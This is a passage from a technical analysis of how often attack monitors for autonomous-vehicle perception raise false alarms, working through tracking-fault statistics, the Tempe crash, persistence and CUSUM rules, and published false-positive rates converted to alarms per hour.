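Half of the labels in TruckScenes are for objects more than 75 metres away, where nuScenes does not score detections. About 40% of the objects move faster than 20 metres a second, and 39% are less than 41% visible. The two scores also come from separately trained versions of CenterPoint.

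Weather seems to affect tracking within TruckScenes. MCTrack's AMOTA was 41.4% in clear weather, 18.3% in rain and 17.3% in fog. But even the clear-weather score is far below the 73% that good trackers reach on nuScenes, so bad weather probably explains only part of the gap between the two datasets.

The difference in identity switches is even larger. The correct matches, misses and switches that Xu and colleagues report add up to 71,339 labelled boxes. CenterPoint's own tracker made 7,278 switches, or about one for every ten boxes. At two labelled frames a second, that equals about 730 switches per object-hour, compared with 40 on nuScenes. Speed is a likely reason, because fast objects are harder to match across the half-second between labels. The 18-fold difference should therefore not be attributed to weather or motorway driving alone.

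The effects of several conditions may not add up. In their 2026 version, Joshi and colleagues report that rain, fog and night together lowered average precision by 37.2%, more than the sum of their separate effects. Yet they also give a drop of 18.5% to 22.1% for individual types of weather, so rain and fog alone should add up to at least 37%. These figures do not support a reliable rule for combining conditions, so a team that often drives in rain at night should measure that combination directly.

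### The Tempe crash

Some objects are close and visible but do not fit any one class. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed record of what the software reported. Nobody was attacking the vehicle, and the system recorded no sensor failures.

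| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
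| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time her class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and either treated her as stationary or assumed a typical path for the new class. It had detected her for more than four seconds before it predicted, 1.2 seconds before impact, that she would be fully in the car's path.

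Other failures contributed to the crash. The software did not predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk unless it had tracked them continuously as pedestrians. The human operator, who was supposed to watch the road, had been streaming a television show. Because Uber was concerned about false alarms, it had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, which used up most of the remaining time. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

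This sequence would have looked very suspicious in an attack monitor's input. Over 4.4 seconds, the table shows five separate class changes, plus several more between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds. A monitor that raised an alarm at every class change would have done so more than once a second because of one person. A motion-prediction check that relied on the same history would also have lost its reference at each change.

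A few ambiguous objects can therefore produce a large share of all class flips. People pushing bicycles, riding mobility scooters or carrying large objects are worth tagging separately, even if they are rare in the recording. A route past a cycle-hire station could include many more of them than a public dataset.

### Weighting fault rates by route

Once a team has a fault rate for each condition, it can estimate the total for a route:

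faults per hour = sum of (share of driving time × objects in view × faults per object-hour)

The example below compares a motorway haul with a city delivery route, counting identity switches as faults. The motorway mix comes from TruckDrive. About 85% of its 3,828 sequences are on highways and 10% are at night, and 20% of the data has fog, rain or snow. Ghilotti and colleagues do not report how often these conditions occur together, so the table is calculated as if they were independent. "City" covers all roads other than highways.

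The starting rate is from DSC-Track on nuScenes, which made about 21 identity switches per object-hour. With roughly 17 objects in view, that is about 360 switches an hour. For the motorway, the example assumes eight objects in view, half of them beyond 80 metres with twice the switch rate, as in the racing data. This gives 8 × 21 × 1.5, or about 250 switches an hour. Asterisks mark values that rest on assumptions.

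| Condition | Faults per hour in this condition | Motorway haul: share of time | Motorway haul: faults | City delivery: share of time | City delivery: faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, dry, day | 250* | 61.3%* | 153 | 8%* | 20 |
| Motorway, dry, night | 375* | 6.5%* | 24 | 1%* | 4 |
| Motorway, rain, fog or snow | 500* | 16.9%* | 85 | 1%* | 5 |
| City, dry, day | 360 | 11.0%* | 40 | 65%* | 234 |
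| City, dry, night | 540* | 1.2%* | 6 | 10%* | 54 |
| City, rain, fog or snow | 720* | 3.1%* | 22 | 15%* | 108 |
| **Total per hour** | | | **330** | | **425** |

The night rates assume 1.5 times as many faults as in dry daylight, and the bad-weather rates assume twice as many. The 360 for dry city driving is approximate because nuScenes also contains some night and rain. Faults tied to particular places can be added separately. For example, four tunnel exits an hour with six lost objects at each would add 24 faults an hour.

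Changing one assumption at a time shows which measurements matter most. If night driving caused no extra faults, the motorway total would fall by only about 10 an hour. If the motorway had 20 objects in view instead of eight, the total would more than double, to about 720. If the motorway rate per object were 18 times the city rate, as the comparison between TruckScenes and nuScenes would suggest, the total would be about 3,200. A team planning for this route should therefore record busy motorway traffic at the vehicle's normal frame rate before refining the night-time figure.

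## How long natural faults last and what a persistence rule can filter

A fault rate per hour gives a one-frame flicker the same weight as a five-second gap. Many monitors distinguish them with a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only when an inconsistency lasts a set number of frames. Wu and colleagues' monitor waits three frames after losing an object. Li and Velipasalar's monitor runs the detector on each camera frame and on a copy with fewer colour levels, and raises an alarm if the two results differ too much in three frames in a row. Requiring three frames instead of one raised its accuracy from 68–72% to 74–85%, depending on the attack.

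Li and Velipasalar chose three frames because a published attack on trackers needed three, but how many false alarms a persistence rule removes depends on how long natural faults last.

### Ten minutes of simulated driving

Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, measured how long missed detections last in YOLOv3, the detector in Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo. They drove a simulated car by hand around a map of San Francisco for 10 minutes and counted how many frames in a row the detector missed each pedestrian or vehicle. The simulator's cameras ran at 15 frames a second, so each recorded about 9,000 frames.

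The lengths of these runs followed an exponential distribution, so short runs were the most common. A run that had already lasted ten frames was as likely to continue as one that had just begun. If the average run lasted five frames, about 1 in 100 would last more than 20 frames and 1 in 10,000 more than 41.

Jha and colleagues counted an object as missed if its box overlapped the true one by less than 60%. A box 20 pixels wide fails this test if it is more than 5 pixels off to one side. Some of the runs of misses are therefore only jitter in the box's position, and a monitor that checks only whether an object is present would find fewer or shorter runs. The 10-minute drive was also too short to measure the longest runs. A fault that occurs once an hour would usually not appear in it, yet whether a monitor can meet a target of one false alarm an hour depends on such faults.

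### The persistence formula

Suppose faults start λ times an hour, and each continues to the next frame with probability q. Every fault lasts at least one frame, a share q reaches the second frame, q² reaches the third, and q^(k−1) reaches frame k. A rule that fires at frame k therefore leaves:

false alarms per hour = λq^(k−1)

Solving for k gives the number of frames needed to meet a target:

k = 1 + ln(λ / target) / ln(1/q), rounded up

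The table uses λ = 10,000, which lies within the earlier estimate of 5,200 to 30,200 gaps an hour for ten objects in view.

| Chance of continuing, q | Average fault | Alarms per hour, 3-frame rule | Alarms per hour, 10-frame rule | Frames needed for one alarm an hour | Wait at 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 2,500 | 20 | 15 | 1.5 s |
| 0.8 | 5 frames | 6,400 | 1,342 | 43 | 4.3 s |
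| 0.9 | 10 frames | 8,100 | 3,874 | 89 | 8.9 s |

A three-frame rule removes 75% of the alarms if q, the probability that a fault continues into the next frame, is 0.5, but only 19% if q is 0.9. How long faults last matters much more than how many there are. Halving the number of faults shortens the necessary wait by one frame at q = 0.5 and by about three frames at q = 0.8, while reducing q from 0.8 to 0.5 shortens it by 28 frames.

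The value of q depends on the frame rate. A fault with a 0.8 chance of lasting another tenth of a second has a 0.93 chance of lasting another thirtieth, so a camera at 30 frames a second would need 125 frames instead of 43. The wait would still be about 4.2 seconds, so seconds are the safer unit for comparing systems.

Waiting also delays the response to an attack. In a scenario with a stopped car ahead, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) assumes that the tracker loses the car after 9 consecutive misses and that 5 more misses lead to a crash. A rule that waits 15 frames would therefore respond too late.

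### Why frames are not independent

A common shortcut is to assume that misses are independent and multiply the miss rate by itself for each extra frame. With a 5% miss rate and the 360,000 object-frames an hour from the earlier ten-object example, a detector would miss the same object four frames in a row about 360,000 × 0.05⁴ = 2.3 times an hour. It would miss five in a row about 0.1 times an hour, so a five-frame rule would seem to be enough under this assumption.

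But the same miss rate can come from fewer, longer faults. A 5% rate means 18,000 missed object-frames an hour. If q is 0.8, the average fault lasts five frames, so there are 3,600 faults an hour. A five-frame rule leaves 3,600 × 0.8⁴, or about 1,475 alarms an hour, about 13,000 times the shortcut's estimate. Cutting that to one an hour would take a 38-frame rule.

The share of frames a detector misses is separate from how long each miss lasts. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) sets the two separately in its simulations, with misses lasting up to 10 seconds on average. Length can make a large difference even when the share stays the same. *GateTrace* (2026), which covers crowd counting rather than driving, removed half of a system's observations of people crossing a line. The system still found about 90% of the crossings when the missing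 observations were scattered, but only 22% when they were consecutive.

Motro and Ghosh (2019) explain in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that misses cluster because a detector tends to repeat a mistake on the same object when the surroundings have barely changed. In one KITTI sequence, a LiDAR detector missed a car for three frames, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. A tracker that modeled misses as independent, with a 5% miss rate, would have calculated an 11% chance that the car still existed. Modeling misses as persistent, with the same overall miss rate, raised that chance to 87.5%.

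False detections persist too. In another KITTI sequence, the detector classified a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together as a vehicle for several frames, until the viewing angle changed. Allowing for persistent false detections raised the MOTA of Motro and Ghosh's tracker from 81.4% to 86.6% with a strong detector and from 60.6% to 74.7% with a simpler one. Allowing for persistent misses added only 0.2 and 1.3 points, perhaps because the tracker already accounted for occlusion. A monitor that checks for objects that appear suddenly therefore needs its own values of λ and q, measured on false detections.

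### Gaps in real driving

The most useful evidence from real roads comes from *Immortal Tracker*, in which Wang and colleagues varied how long a tracker keeps a lost vehicle. On the Waymo Open Dataset, at 10 frames a second, keeping lost vehicles for 50 frames instead of 2 cut identity switches to one-twentieth. Most gaps longer than 2 frames therefore ended within 5 seconds. Keeping vehicles even longer prevented up to 17% of the remaining switches.

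These results allow a rough estimate of q. If the gaps followed the persistence formula, q^48 would equal 1/20, so q would be about 0.94. Some of the remaining switches probably had causes other than a long gap. If we exclude the switches that a longer wait did not prevent, q falls to about 0.91. Both values are higher than the 0.8 in the example above.

In the earlier Waymo results, CenterPoint switched vehicle identities about 2,600 times an hour, nearly always because a track ended too early. If 2,600 gaps an hour outlast two frames, a persistence rule would have to wait roughly 83 to 129 frames, or 8 to 13 seconds, to reduce false alarms to one an hour. This estimate covers vehicles in every direction and includes those that were actually out of sight, so a monitor that detects occlusion could use a shorter wait. It also assumes that the pattern continues beyond 5 seconds, which is hard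 to check in 20-second scenes.

Results from nuScenes suggest a similar scale but cannot be used to set a value for q. *PolarMOT* (2022) reports three tracking results in which the longest gap in each object's track averaged 0.67 to 0.96 seconds. Caesar and colleagues, who defined this measure, count an object the tracker never finds as one gap lasting the object's whole time in view, so a few such objects can raise the average considerably.

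None of these measurements gives the distribution of gap lengths for a current camera detector on driving video. The closest is the YOLOv8n test on one walking person in *Moving Like a Human*, which had 88 gaps averaging 0.18 seconds. If they had followed the persistence formula, the expected number of gaps longer than a second would have been about 0.2, but there were three.

### When a few faults last much longer

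One would expect a surplus of long gaps when faults have different causes. A score that wavers around the confidence threshold usually recovers within a frame or two, while a car half hidden behind a lorry can stay undetected for seconds.

Suppose there are 10,000 faults an hour. For 9,900 of them, the chance q of lasting another frame is 0.5, and for the other 100 it is 0.95. The average fault lasts 2.18 frames. A team that calculated a single q from this average would get 0.54 and expect a 16-frame rule to leave about one alarm an hour. The rule would actually leave about 47, almost all from the 100 faults with the higher q. Reducing that to about one an hour would take a 91-frame rule.

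Averages are therefore a poor basis for choosing k. Counting how many faults in clean recordings reach 5, 10, 20 and 40 frames is better. If the share of faults that survive one more frame rises with their length, the recording contains a mixture, and the simple formula will underestimate the number of alarms.

Splitting the data by condition makes the formula more reliable. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, did this for Apollo on nuScenes, estimating separate probabilities for four levels of visibility and for zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide around the vehicle. They used neighbouring zones to smooth the estimates for zones with few observations. If 800 of 1,000 missed frames are followed by another miss of the same object, q is 0.8. The probabilities apply to the half-second steps between nuScenes labels. A q of 0.5 per half-second corresponds to about 0.87 per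 tenth of a second, if the object stays undetected between labels.

### Deciding what counts as a fault

Measured durations also depend on how the start and end of a fault are defined. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) notes that a test may deliberately ignore a single missed frame if it is irrelevant to driving. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) instead counts brief drops in score, where a frame's score falls by at least 10% and the frames on either side score at least 0.5. A drop from 0.7 to 0.6 would qualify, although a monitor that receives only detections above a threshold of 0.5 would not register it. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* counts a gap only if the detector had found the person continuously for half a second beforehand, which excludes people who are just coming into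 view.

When estimating alarms, gaps should be defined in terms of the monitor's input. A monitor that reads the detector's boxes is exposed to every gap, but one that reads tracks may receive extrapolated positions instead. *Towards Accurate State Estimation* (2025) tested how well a tracker bridges gaps by deleting 10 or 20 consecutive detections of KITTI objects that had been in view for at least 35 frames. Its tracker made three identity switches in each test, and 11 and 14 fragmentations respectively. If such a tracker also passes on its extrapolated boxes, it acts as a persistence rule itself, and the monitor's wait begins only when the tracker stops extrapolating.

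### Voting over several frames

A rule that requires consecutive faulty frames resets after one good frame. An attacker who suppresses a detection in most frames but not all could therefore avoid an alarm. A k-of-n rule avoids this problem by firing when at least k of the last n frames are faulty, even if they aren't consecutive.

Ordinary flicker can satisfy such a rule more easily. The detector missed the parked car from the earlier example in five of ten frames at a confidence threshold of 0.7. The table shows how three rules apply to that car. The last column shows a cumulative sum, explained below.

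| Frame | Detector | Misses in a row | Misses in the last five frames | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Found | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Missed | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | Found | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | Missed | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 7 | Found | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | Missed | 1 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 9 | Missed | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | Found | 0 | 3 | 2.3 |

A rule that requires three misses in a row never fires, but a 3-of-5 rule fires at frame 6. With the same k, a k-of-n rule fires at least as often as one that requires k misses in a row, so it needs a higher k to reach the same false-alarm rate.

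A team can tune the rule by first choosing n from the longest delay it can accept. It can then replay clean recordings, count the separate alarms per hour for each value of k, and take the lowest k that meets the target rate. If no k up to n meets the target, the window is too short.

Calculating k from the miss rate alone repeats the mistake of assuming that misses are independent. At a 5% miss rate, the binomial formula predicts at least 5 bad frames out of 10 in about 23 of an hour's 360,000 windows. But every run of five misses satisfies a 5-of-10 rule, so the 3,600 faults an hour in the earlier example would trigger the rule at least 1,475 times.

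### The cumulative sum test

Voting treats every bad frame alike. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, can also take account of how bad each frame is:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − b)

Here z(t) measures the inconsistency in frame t, such as the distance between a box and its predicted position, and b is an allowance for normal error. The sum rises while errors exceed the allowance, falls when they are smaller, and never drops below zero. When it passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and resets the sum. Several moderate errors in the same direction can therefore cause an alarm even if none would alone.

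In the table, z is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and the allowance b is 0.3, so each miss adds 0.7 and each detection subtracts 0.3. With a threshold of 3, five misses in a row cause an alarm. The parked car causes none within ten frames, but if its pattern repeated, the sum would pass 3 at frame 14. An allowance of 0.6 would prevent this because it exceeds the car's 50% miss rate. The allowance must therefore exceed the error level of the worst objects the monitor should tolerate, because the average over all objects would be too low.

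Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, show how to choose the threshold for a desired false-alarm rate. They first set the allowance high enough to stop the sum from growing indefinitely in normal operation. They then approximate the sum as a Markov chain, which moves between a limited number of levels with known probabilities, and calculate the average number of steps before it passes a given threshold. At 360,000 object-frames an hour, one false alarm an hour requires an average of 360,000 steps.

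Their method assumes a linear system with random noise that is independent from one moment to the next, and they demonstrate it on a simulated chemical reactor. Because detector errors come in runs, a threshold calculated this way would be too low for driving perception. A team can use it as a starting value and raise it until the false alarm rate on replayed clean driving meets the target.

Long natural faults are still a problem with CUSUM. In the example with 3,600 faults an hour and a q of 0.8, the threshold would have to be at least 25.9 to avoid an alarm after 37 consecutive misses. CUSUM is more useful for detecting small, lasting errors in position, which a frame-by-frame limit would miss.

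### Merging alarms from one event

Even a well-tuned monitor can raise several alarms for one event. In the earlier example, the pedestrian behind the van set off two checks 0.3 seconds apart. A tunnel exit can make the detector lose six cars at once.

A simple merging rule counts alarms as one incident if they occur close together in time and space. It can keep an alarm open while the same track remains inconsistent, and add to that alarm any new track that starts near the lost object's predicted position. Alarms on many objects in the same frame can also count as one incident with a shared cause. The Waymo results suggest that a time limit of about 5 seconds would cover most vehicles that disappear and return.

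Time alone is a poor criterion in busy traffic. Suppose that alarms occur at random r times an hour, and the monitor merges any alarm that follows another within w hours. The number of merged incidents is:

incidents per hour = r × e^(−rw)

If alarms less than 5 seconds apart are merged into one incident, 720 alarms an hour become 265 incidents. But 3,600 alarms an hour become only 24, because the alarms are close enough together to form long chains, so the worse monitor appears ten times better. If each alarm stays on for 5 seconds, the first monitor is in alarm 63% of the time and the second 99%. Requiring merged alarms to be close in space prevents many of these chains, and reporting the total time in alarm shows the effect of those that remain.

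### Bursts in heavy traffic

Heavy traffic puts more objects in view, which raises λ, and keeps more of them partly hidden for long periods, which raises q. The two effects multiply. If a team chooses a 15-frame rule on quiet roads with 10,000 faults an hour and a q of 0.5, the rule leaves 0.6 alarms an hour. In dense traffic with 40,000 faults an hour and a q of 0.8, the same rule leaves about 1,760, or one every two seconds. If dense traffic makes up 5% of driving time, the overall average is 89 alarms an hour, which is far from the rate in either condition.

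A monitor can have the same problem even if it meets its target on average. A vehicle might have 0.1 alarms an hour during nine hours of quiet driving and 9.1 during one hour in a city, which averages exactly one an hour. If alarms occurred at random at a steady one an hour, the chance of three or more in any given 10 minutes would be 0.07%. During the city hour, it is about 20%.

Counting alarms in 10-minute blocks reveals such bursts. If alarms occur independently at a constant rate, the variance of the counts should be close to their average. Six blocks with 0, 0, 0, 9, 0 and 3 alarms have an average of 2 but a variance of 13.2. A team that finds a variance this far above the average should report separate rates for quiet and heavy traffic, along with the number of alarms in the worst 10 minutes.

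## Converting published false-positive rates into alarms per hour

Few papers on attack monitors report false alarms per hour of driving. The hourly figures below are calculated from published false-positive rates, frame rates and dataset sizes. Most are in the hundreds or thousands.

### PercepGuard

PercepGuard, the monitor that infers an object's class from how its boxes move, had a false-positive rate of 5% on BDD100K. One check covers one object's track. Man and colleagues count 130,000 objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds, or 17.8 hours of driving, which matches the 7,300 tracks an hour given earlier for BDD100K:

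false alarms per hour = 7,300 × 0.05 = about 370

If PercepGuard checked every object, it would therefore raise a false alarm about every ten seconds.

Other tests of PercepGuard gave false-positive rates from 3% to 23%. The highest comes from *PhySense*, in which Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared PercepGuard with their own monitor. The table applies each rate to the same 7,300 objects an hour.

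| Test of PercepGuard | False-positive rate | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, using each object's surroundings instead of its boxes | 3% | 220 |
| BDD100K, standard version | 5% | 370 |
| Simulated driving | 8% | 585 |
| Trained on simulated driving, tested on BDD100K | 17% | 1,240 |
| Retest by Yu and colleagues | 23.3% | 1,700 |

Training the monitor on simulated traffic raised its false-positive rate on the same real videos from 5% to 17%. A team that trains on one city and drives in another should also expect an increase, though probably a smaller one. In simulation, giving the monitor the vehicle's own speed made attacks much easier to detect but left the false-positive rate at about 8%.

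In the retest, PercepGuard often classified pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles. Yu and colleagues think this is partly because its training included boxes distorted by attacks on vehicles. They also noticed that some attacked objects were missing from some frames and so seemed to jump between positions, and PercepGuard took some cyclists for faster-moving vehicles. These gaps came from attacks that worked only intermittently, but natural flicker leaves the same kind of gap.

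### What the 5% leaves out

Man and colleagues used about 5,000 of the 130,000 objects, from five classes (bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks), because the full dataset is so unbalanced. If the classes in their sample were roughly equal in size, the 5% false-positive rate counts buses as heavily as cars, although cars are far more common on the road. Suppose that 80% of objects on the road are cars. If PercepGuard were wrong on 2% of cars and 5.75% of everything else, the five-class average would be 5%, but the rate in traffic would be 2.75%, or about 200 alarms an hour. If it were wrong on 8% of cars and 4.25% of everything else, the average would still be 5%, but the rate in traffic would be 7.25%, or about 530 alarms an hour.

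The test also left out most of the tracking errors described earlier. Man and colleagues used real YOLOv3 boxes but linked them into tracks by matching them to the labelled boxes. This prevents identity switches and excludes false detections, which match no label. A monitor on the road would have to check both kinds of error.

Identity switches would add few alarms, since 300 extra tracks an hour at a 5% false-positive rate would cause only 15. The 3,900 false tracks an hour estimated earlier for one nuScenes tracker matter more, because a false pedestrian need not move like a real one. If PercepGuard disagreed with the detector on a quarter of those tracks, it would raise about 975 more alarms an hour.

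Man and colleagues calculated the 5% by subtracting PercepGuard's 95% classification accuracy from 100%. This gives the false-alarm rate only if the detector's class is always right. When the detector flips to a wrong class, the alarm goes off even if PercepGuard infers the right one. If this happened to 3% of tracks, it would add about 220 alarms an hour.

Repeated testing can raise the rate further, because PercepGuard updates its answer with every new box and can raise an alarm at any point from about the fifth. The labelled objects average about 25 boxes each, so a typical track gets about 21 tests. Accuracy levels off at four or five frames, so the share of tracks with a wrong answer stays about the same as tracks get longer, but which tracks are wrong may change. Suppose 5% are wrong at frame 5 and 5% at frame 20, with half of those tracks wrong both times. Then 7.5% have raised an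 alarm by frame 20, or about 550 an hour.

If all 21 tests were independent, 1 − 0.95²¹ = 66% of tracks would raise at least one alarm, or about 4,800 tracks an hour. The true figure is probably much closer to 370 than to 4,800, because each test uses mostly the same boxes as the one before it. A team can measure it by replaying clean video and counting the tracks that raise at least one alarm.

Man and colleagues say that five frames take 0.17 seconds, assuming a camera that records 30 frames a second. The BDD100K test video has five frames a second, so the five frames in their test covered one second. At 30 frames a second, an object moves a sixth as far between frames. A pedestrian whose box moves 12 pixels between test frames would move 2 pixels, which is hard to distinguish from the detector's jitter. The 5% rate therefore applies to decisions based on about a second of movement, and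 a monitor that decides in 0.17 seconds could do worse. Using every sixth frame would reproduce the test conditions, but each decision would again take about a second.

### LiDAR monitors on nuScenes

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares three defences against attackers who inject false laser returns to create a ghost object. In this test, each defence makes one decision per LiDAR frame, so a false positive is a clean frame flagged as attacked.

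- CARLO uses the fact that a solid object blocks the laser. It looks at where the returns fall in and around a detected box, and treats the object as a ghost if the laser seems to have passed through it. It examines one frame at a time, so it is a baseline for comparison and not a temporal monitor.
- 3D-TC2 is the motion-prediction check by You and colleagues described earlier, which compares detected boxes with a map predicted from past frames.
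- ADoPT, the monitor that Cho and colleagues propose, does not use boxes. It moves the laser points from ten past frames to where they should be now and overlays them on the new frame. It then groups neighbouring points into clusters and discards every cluster that contains a point from the past. Whatever remains has appeared without a history.

The attack was tested in two versions, a dense one with up to 200 false points and a sparse one with up to 64. The table gives separate clean-frame results for each, with the dense version first. nuScenes has two labelled frames a second, or 7,200 an hour.

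| Monitor | Clean frames flagged | Flagged frames per hour | Minutes in alarm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% / 47.9% | 3,400 / 3,450 | 28 / 29 |
| 3D-TC2 with the detector PointPillars | 20.7% / 16.6% | 1,490 / 1,200 | 12 / 10 |
| 3D-TC2 with the detector SECOND | 19.6% / 16.3% | 1,410 / 1,170 | 12 / 10 |
| ADoPT | 4.5% / 9.3% | 320 / 670 | 3 / 6 |

In this test, CARLO flagged 47.2% of clean frames and 48.0% of frames with a dense ghost car, so its alarms were almost useless for telling whether an attack was under way. You et al. quote a detection rate of 94.5% for CARLO from earlier work. Like PercepGuard, CARLO did much worse when the developers of a competing monitor tested it. The new tests may have used less suitable settings, or the original ones may have used easier data. Either way, a published rate may not carry over to a team's own vehicle.

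The 3D-TC2 paper (You et al.) reports how often the method detects attacks but not how often it flags clean frames, so its false-positive rates come only from the comparison by Cho and colleagues. They attribute the false positives to boxes that fit an object badly or match no object. Both are natural detector errors, which their test included and the PercepGuard test did not.

3D-TC2 would probably flag almost every real cyclist detected, because it accepts a box only if the predicted class fills more of it than any other class. In the original experiments, You and colleagues found that cells predicted as "bike" filled only 1% to 10% of the area of cyclist boxes, depending on the distance and the detector. The motion predictor had seen few cyclists in training and classified only about 19% of cyclists correctly. An alarm rate measured on a road without cyclists would therefore be a poor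 estimate of the rate on a road with a cycle lane.

ADoPT's lower rates are also somewhat optimistic. Cho and colleagues tried many combinations of minimum cluster size and maximum distance between points, then chose the one that came closest to detecting every attack without false alarms. They measured the 4.5% and 9.3% on the same data they used to choose the combinations, so the rates would probably be higher on new data.

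The best settings also differ between the two attacks. Dense attacks call for clusters of at least 17 closely packed points, and sparse attacks for at least 9 points spread more widely. The type of attack is not known in advance, so a vehicle might run both settings. If they behaved similarly on other scenes, it would flag between 9.3% of frames (if the sparse setting also flagged every frame the dense one did) and 13.8% (if the two never flagged the same frame), or 670 to 990 frames an hour.

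Cho and colleagues name occlusion as one cause of the alignment errors that lead to ADoPT's false positives. A car that emerges from behind a lorry can form a cluster without any past points, just as an injected car does.

These figures come from a small amount of driving. Cho and colleagues took the dense-attack data from You and colleagues, who used ten nuScenes scenes with 404 labelled frames. If the clean frames came from the same scenes, the first figure in each row is based on about 3.4 minutes of driving, which the hourly conversion multiplies by 18. The same monitor and detector produced rates of 20.7% and 16.6%, probably because the scenes differed, and that difference alone changes the estimate by almost 300 flagged frames an hour.

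### Why the frame rate cannot simply be multiplied up

The nuScenes LiDAR records 20 frames a second, ten times as many as are labeled. Applying the 20.7% rate to all 72,000 frames in an hour gives about 14,900 flagged frames. That is ten times the count for labeled frames alone, but it does not mean ten times as many incidents, because errors occur in runs of consecutive frames.

Time spent in alarm is a safer figure. If the labelled frames are representative of those in between, a 20.7% rate means 745 seconds of alarm an hour at any frame rate. That could be about 250 alarms lasting three seconds each or 7,450 lasting a tenth of a second each.

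Short incidents can also fall between labelled frames. A monitor with many brief alarms could therefore have several times more incidents than flagged labelled frames, while one with a few long alarms would have fewer incidents than flagged labelled frames.

Changing the frame rate can also change the error rate itself. In these tests, the past frames were a tenth of a second apart even though the checked frames were half a second apart. If the past frames came at 20 a second instead, the same number of them would cover half as much time, and objects would move half as far between them. The motion predictor in 3D-TC2 may not have learned to handle such input.

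A slow monitor can raise fewer alarms per hour just because it checks fewer frames. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds to process a frame on Cho and colleagues' computer. If it processed one frame at a time, it could check only about 1,700 frames an hour, and a 4.5% false-positive rate would produce 77 flagged frames instead of 320. It would also skip most of the frames in which an attack could occur.

### PhySense and 8.6 hours of driving

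PhySense, the monitor by Yu and colleagues, infers an object's class from its three-dimensional size, surface texture, behaviour over time and interactions with other road users. For example, other cars will still follow a vehicle that the detector has mislabelled at a constant distance. PhySense combines the evidence for all the objects in the scene and raises an alarm if the class it infers for any of them differs from the detector's.

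Each check covers a sequence of several to several dozen frames that follow one object. Yu and colleagues ran the test with two sizes of adversarial patch, so each dataset has two false-positive rates. The rates were 5.14% and 4.76% on 21,763 sequences from nuScenes, and 5.05% and 5.23% on 26,854 simulated sequences. On 5,212 sequences from KITTI, the rate was 0.00% with both patch sizes.

In traffic like that of BDD100K, with 7,300 objects an hour, the nuScenes rates would give about 350 to 380 false alarms an hour, close to PercepGuard's 370. The nuScenes sequences themselves average about 4,000 an hour over the dataset's 5.5 hours, which would give 190 to 200 false alarms an hour. But Yu and colleagues selected these sequences, so they do not represent all the traffic in the recordings.

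The selection of test objects matters more than the difference between the two estimates. Yu and colleagues kept only objects that the detector classified correctly without an attack and incorrectly with one. This is sensible for testing attack detection, but it removes the objects most likely to cause natural class flips. It would have excluded, for example, a person pushing a bicycle whom the detector alternately classifies as a cyclist and a pedestrian. The 5% therefore measures PhySense's own mistakes on objects that the detector classifies correctly, and the rate on unselected traffic should be higher.

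The zero rate on KITTI comes from the same kind of selection, and KITTI, like nuScenes, supplied some of the examples of road behaviour used to train PhySense. Yu and colleagues do not explain why the rate is 5% on one dataset and zero on the other. Most of the errors they examined were confusions between cars and trucks, so KITTI may contain fewer vehicles of in-between size. They argue that these errors are fairly harmless because an automated vehicle would respond to a car and a truck in much the same way. That is true of the driving decision, but the alarm would still sound unless the designers set the monitor to ignore this mismatch.

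PhySense comes closest to a direct hourly test because Yu and colleagues also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours through car parks, residential areas, main roads and motorways. They recorded video from the car's cameras while target vehicles carried printed patches, screens or projected patterns. PhySense found the right class for a slightly smaller share of misclassified objects than it did on the datasets, because passing traffic sometimes hid the target.

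This result does not include a count of false alarms, so we can't divide by the 8.6 hours to get an hourly rate. The drives also included attacks, so not all of the driving was clean, and the tests with screens and projectors took place mostly in the dark because daylight washed out the patterns. If 5% of objects had set off a false alarm in traffic as dense as in BDD100K, the drives would have produced about 3,100 false alarms. An indoor garage at night has far fewer objects to check, so even a count from these recordings would need separate figures for garages and main roads.

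In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the camera-based boxes with boxes from Apollo's LiDAR detector, and PhySense's accuracy fell to 85.6%. The detector had sometimes missed objects, although nobody had tampered with the laser data. The experiment gives no separate false-positive rate, but it suggests that the results of a monitor like PhySense depend on how reliably the detector finds objects.

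### A rule that flicker satisfies

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks whether sensor data remain consistent in space and time to detect sensor spoofing. *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry* (Xu, Deng and Zhang, 2025) extends the idea to other robots and describes the method in detail.

The method follows small, distinctive points in the camera image, such as corners and edges. From the vehicle's movement and the object's, it predicts where the points inside a detected box should appear in the next frame, then measures how far the real points are from the predictions. Two rules use this error to check objects:

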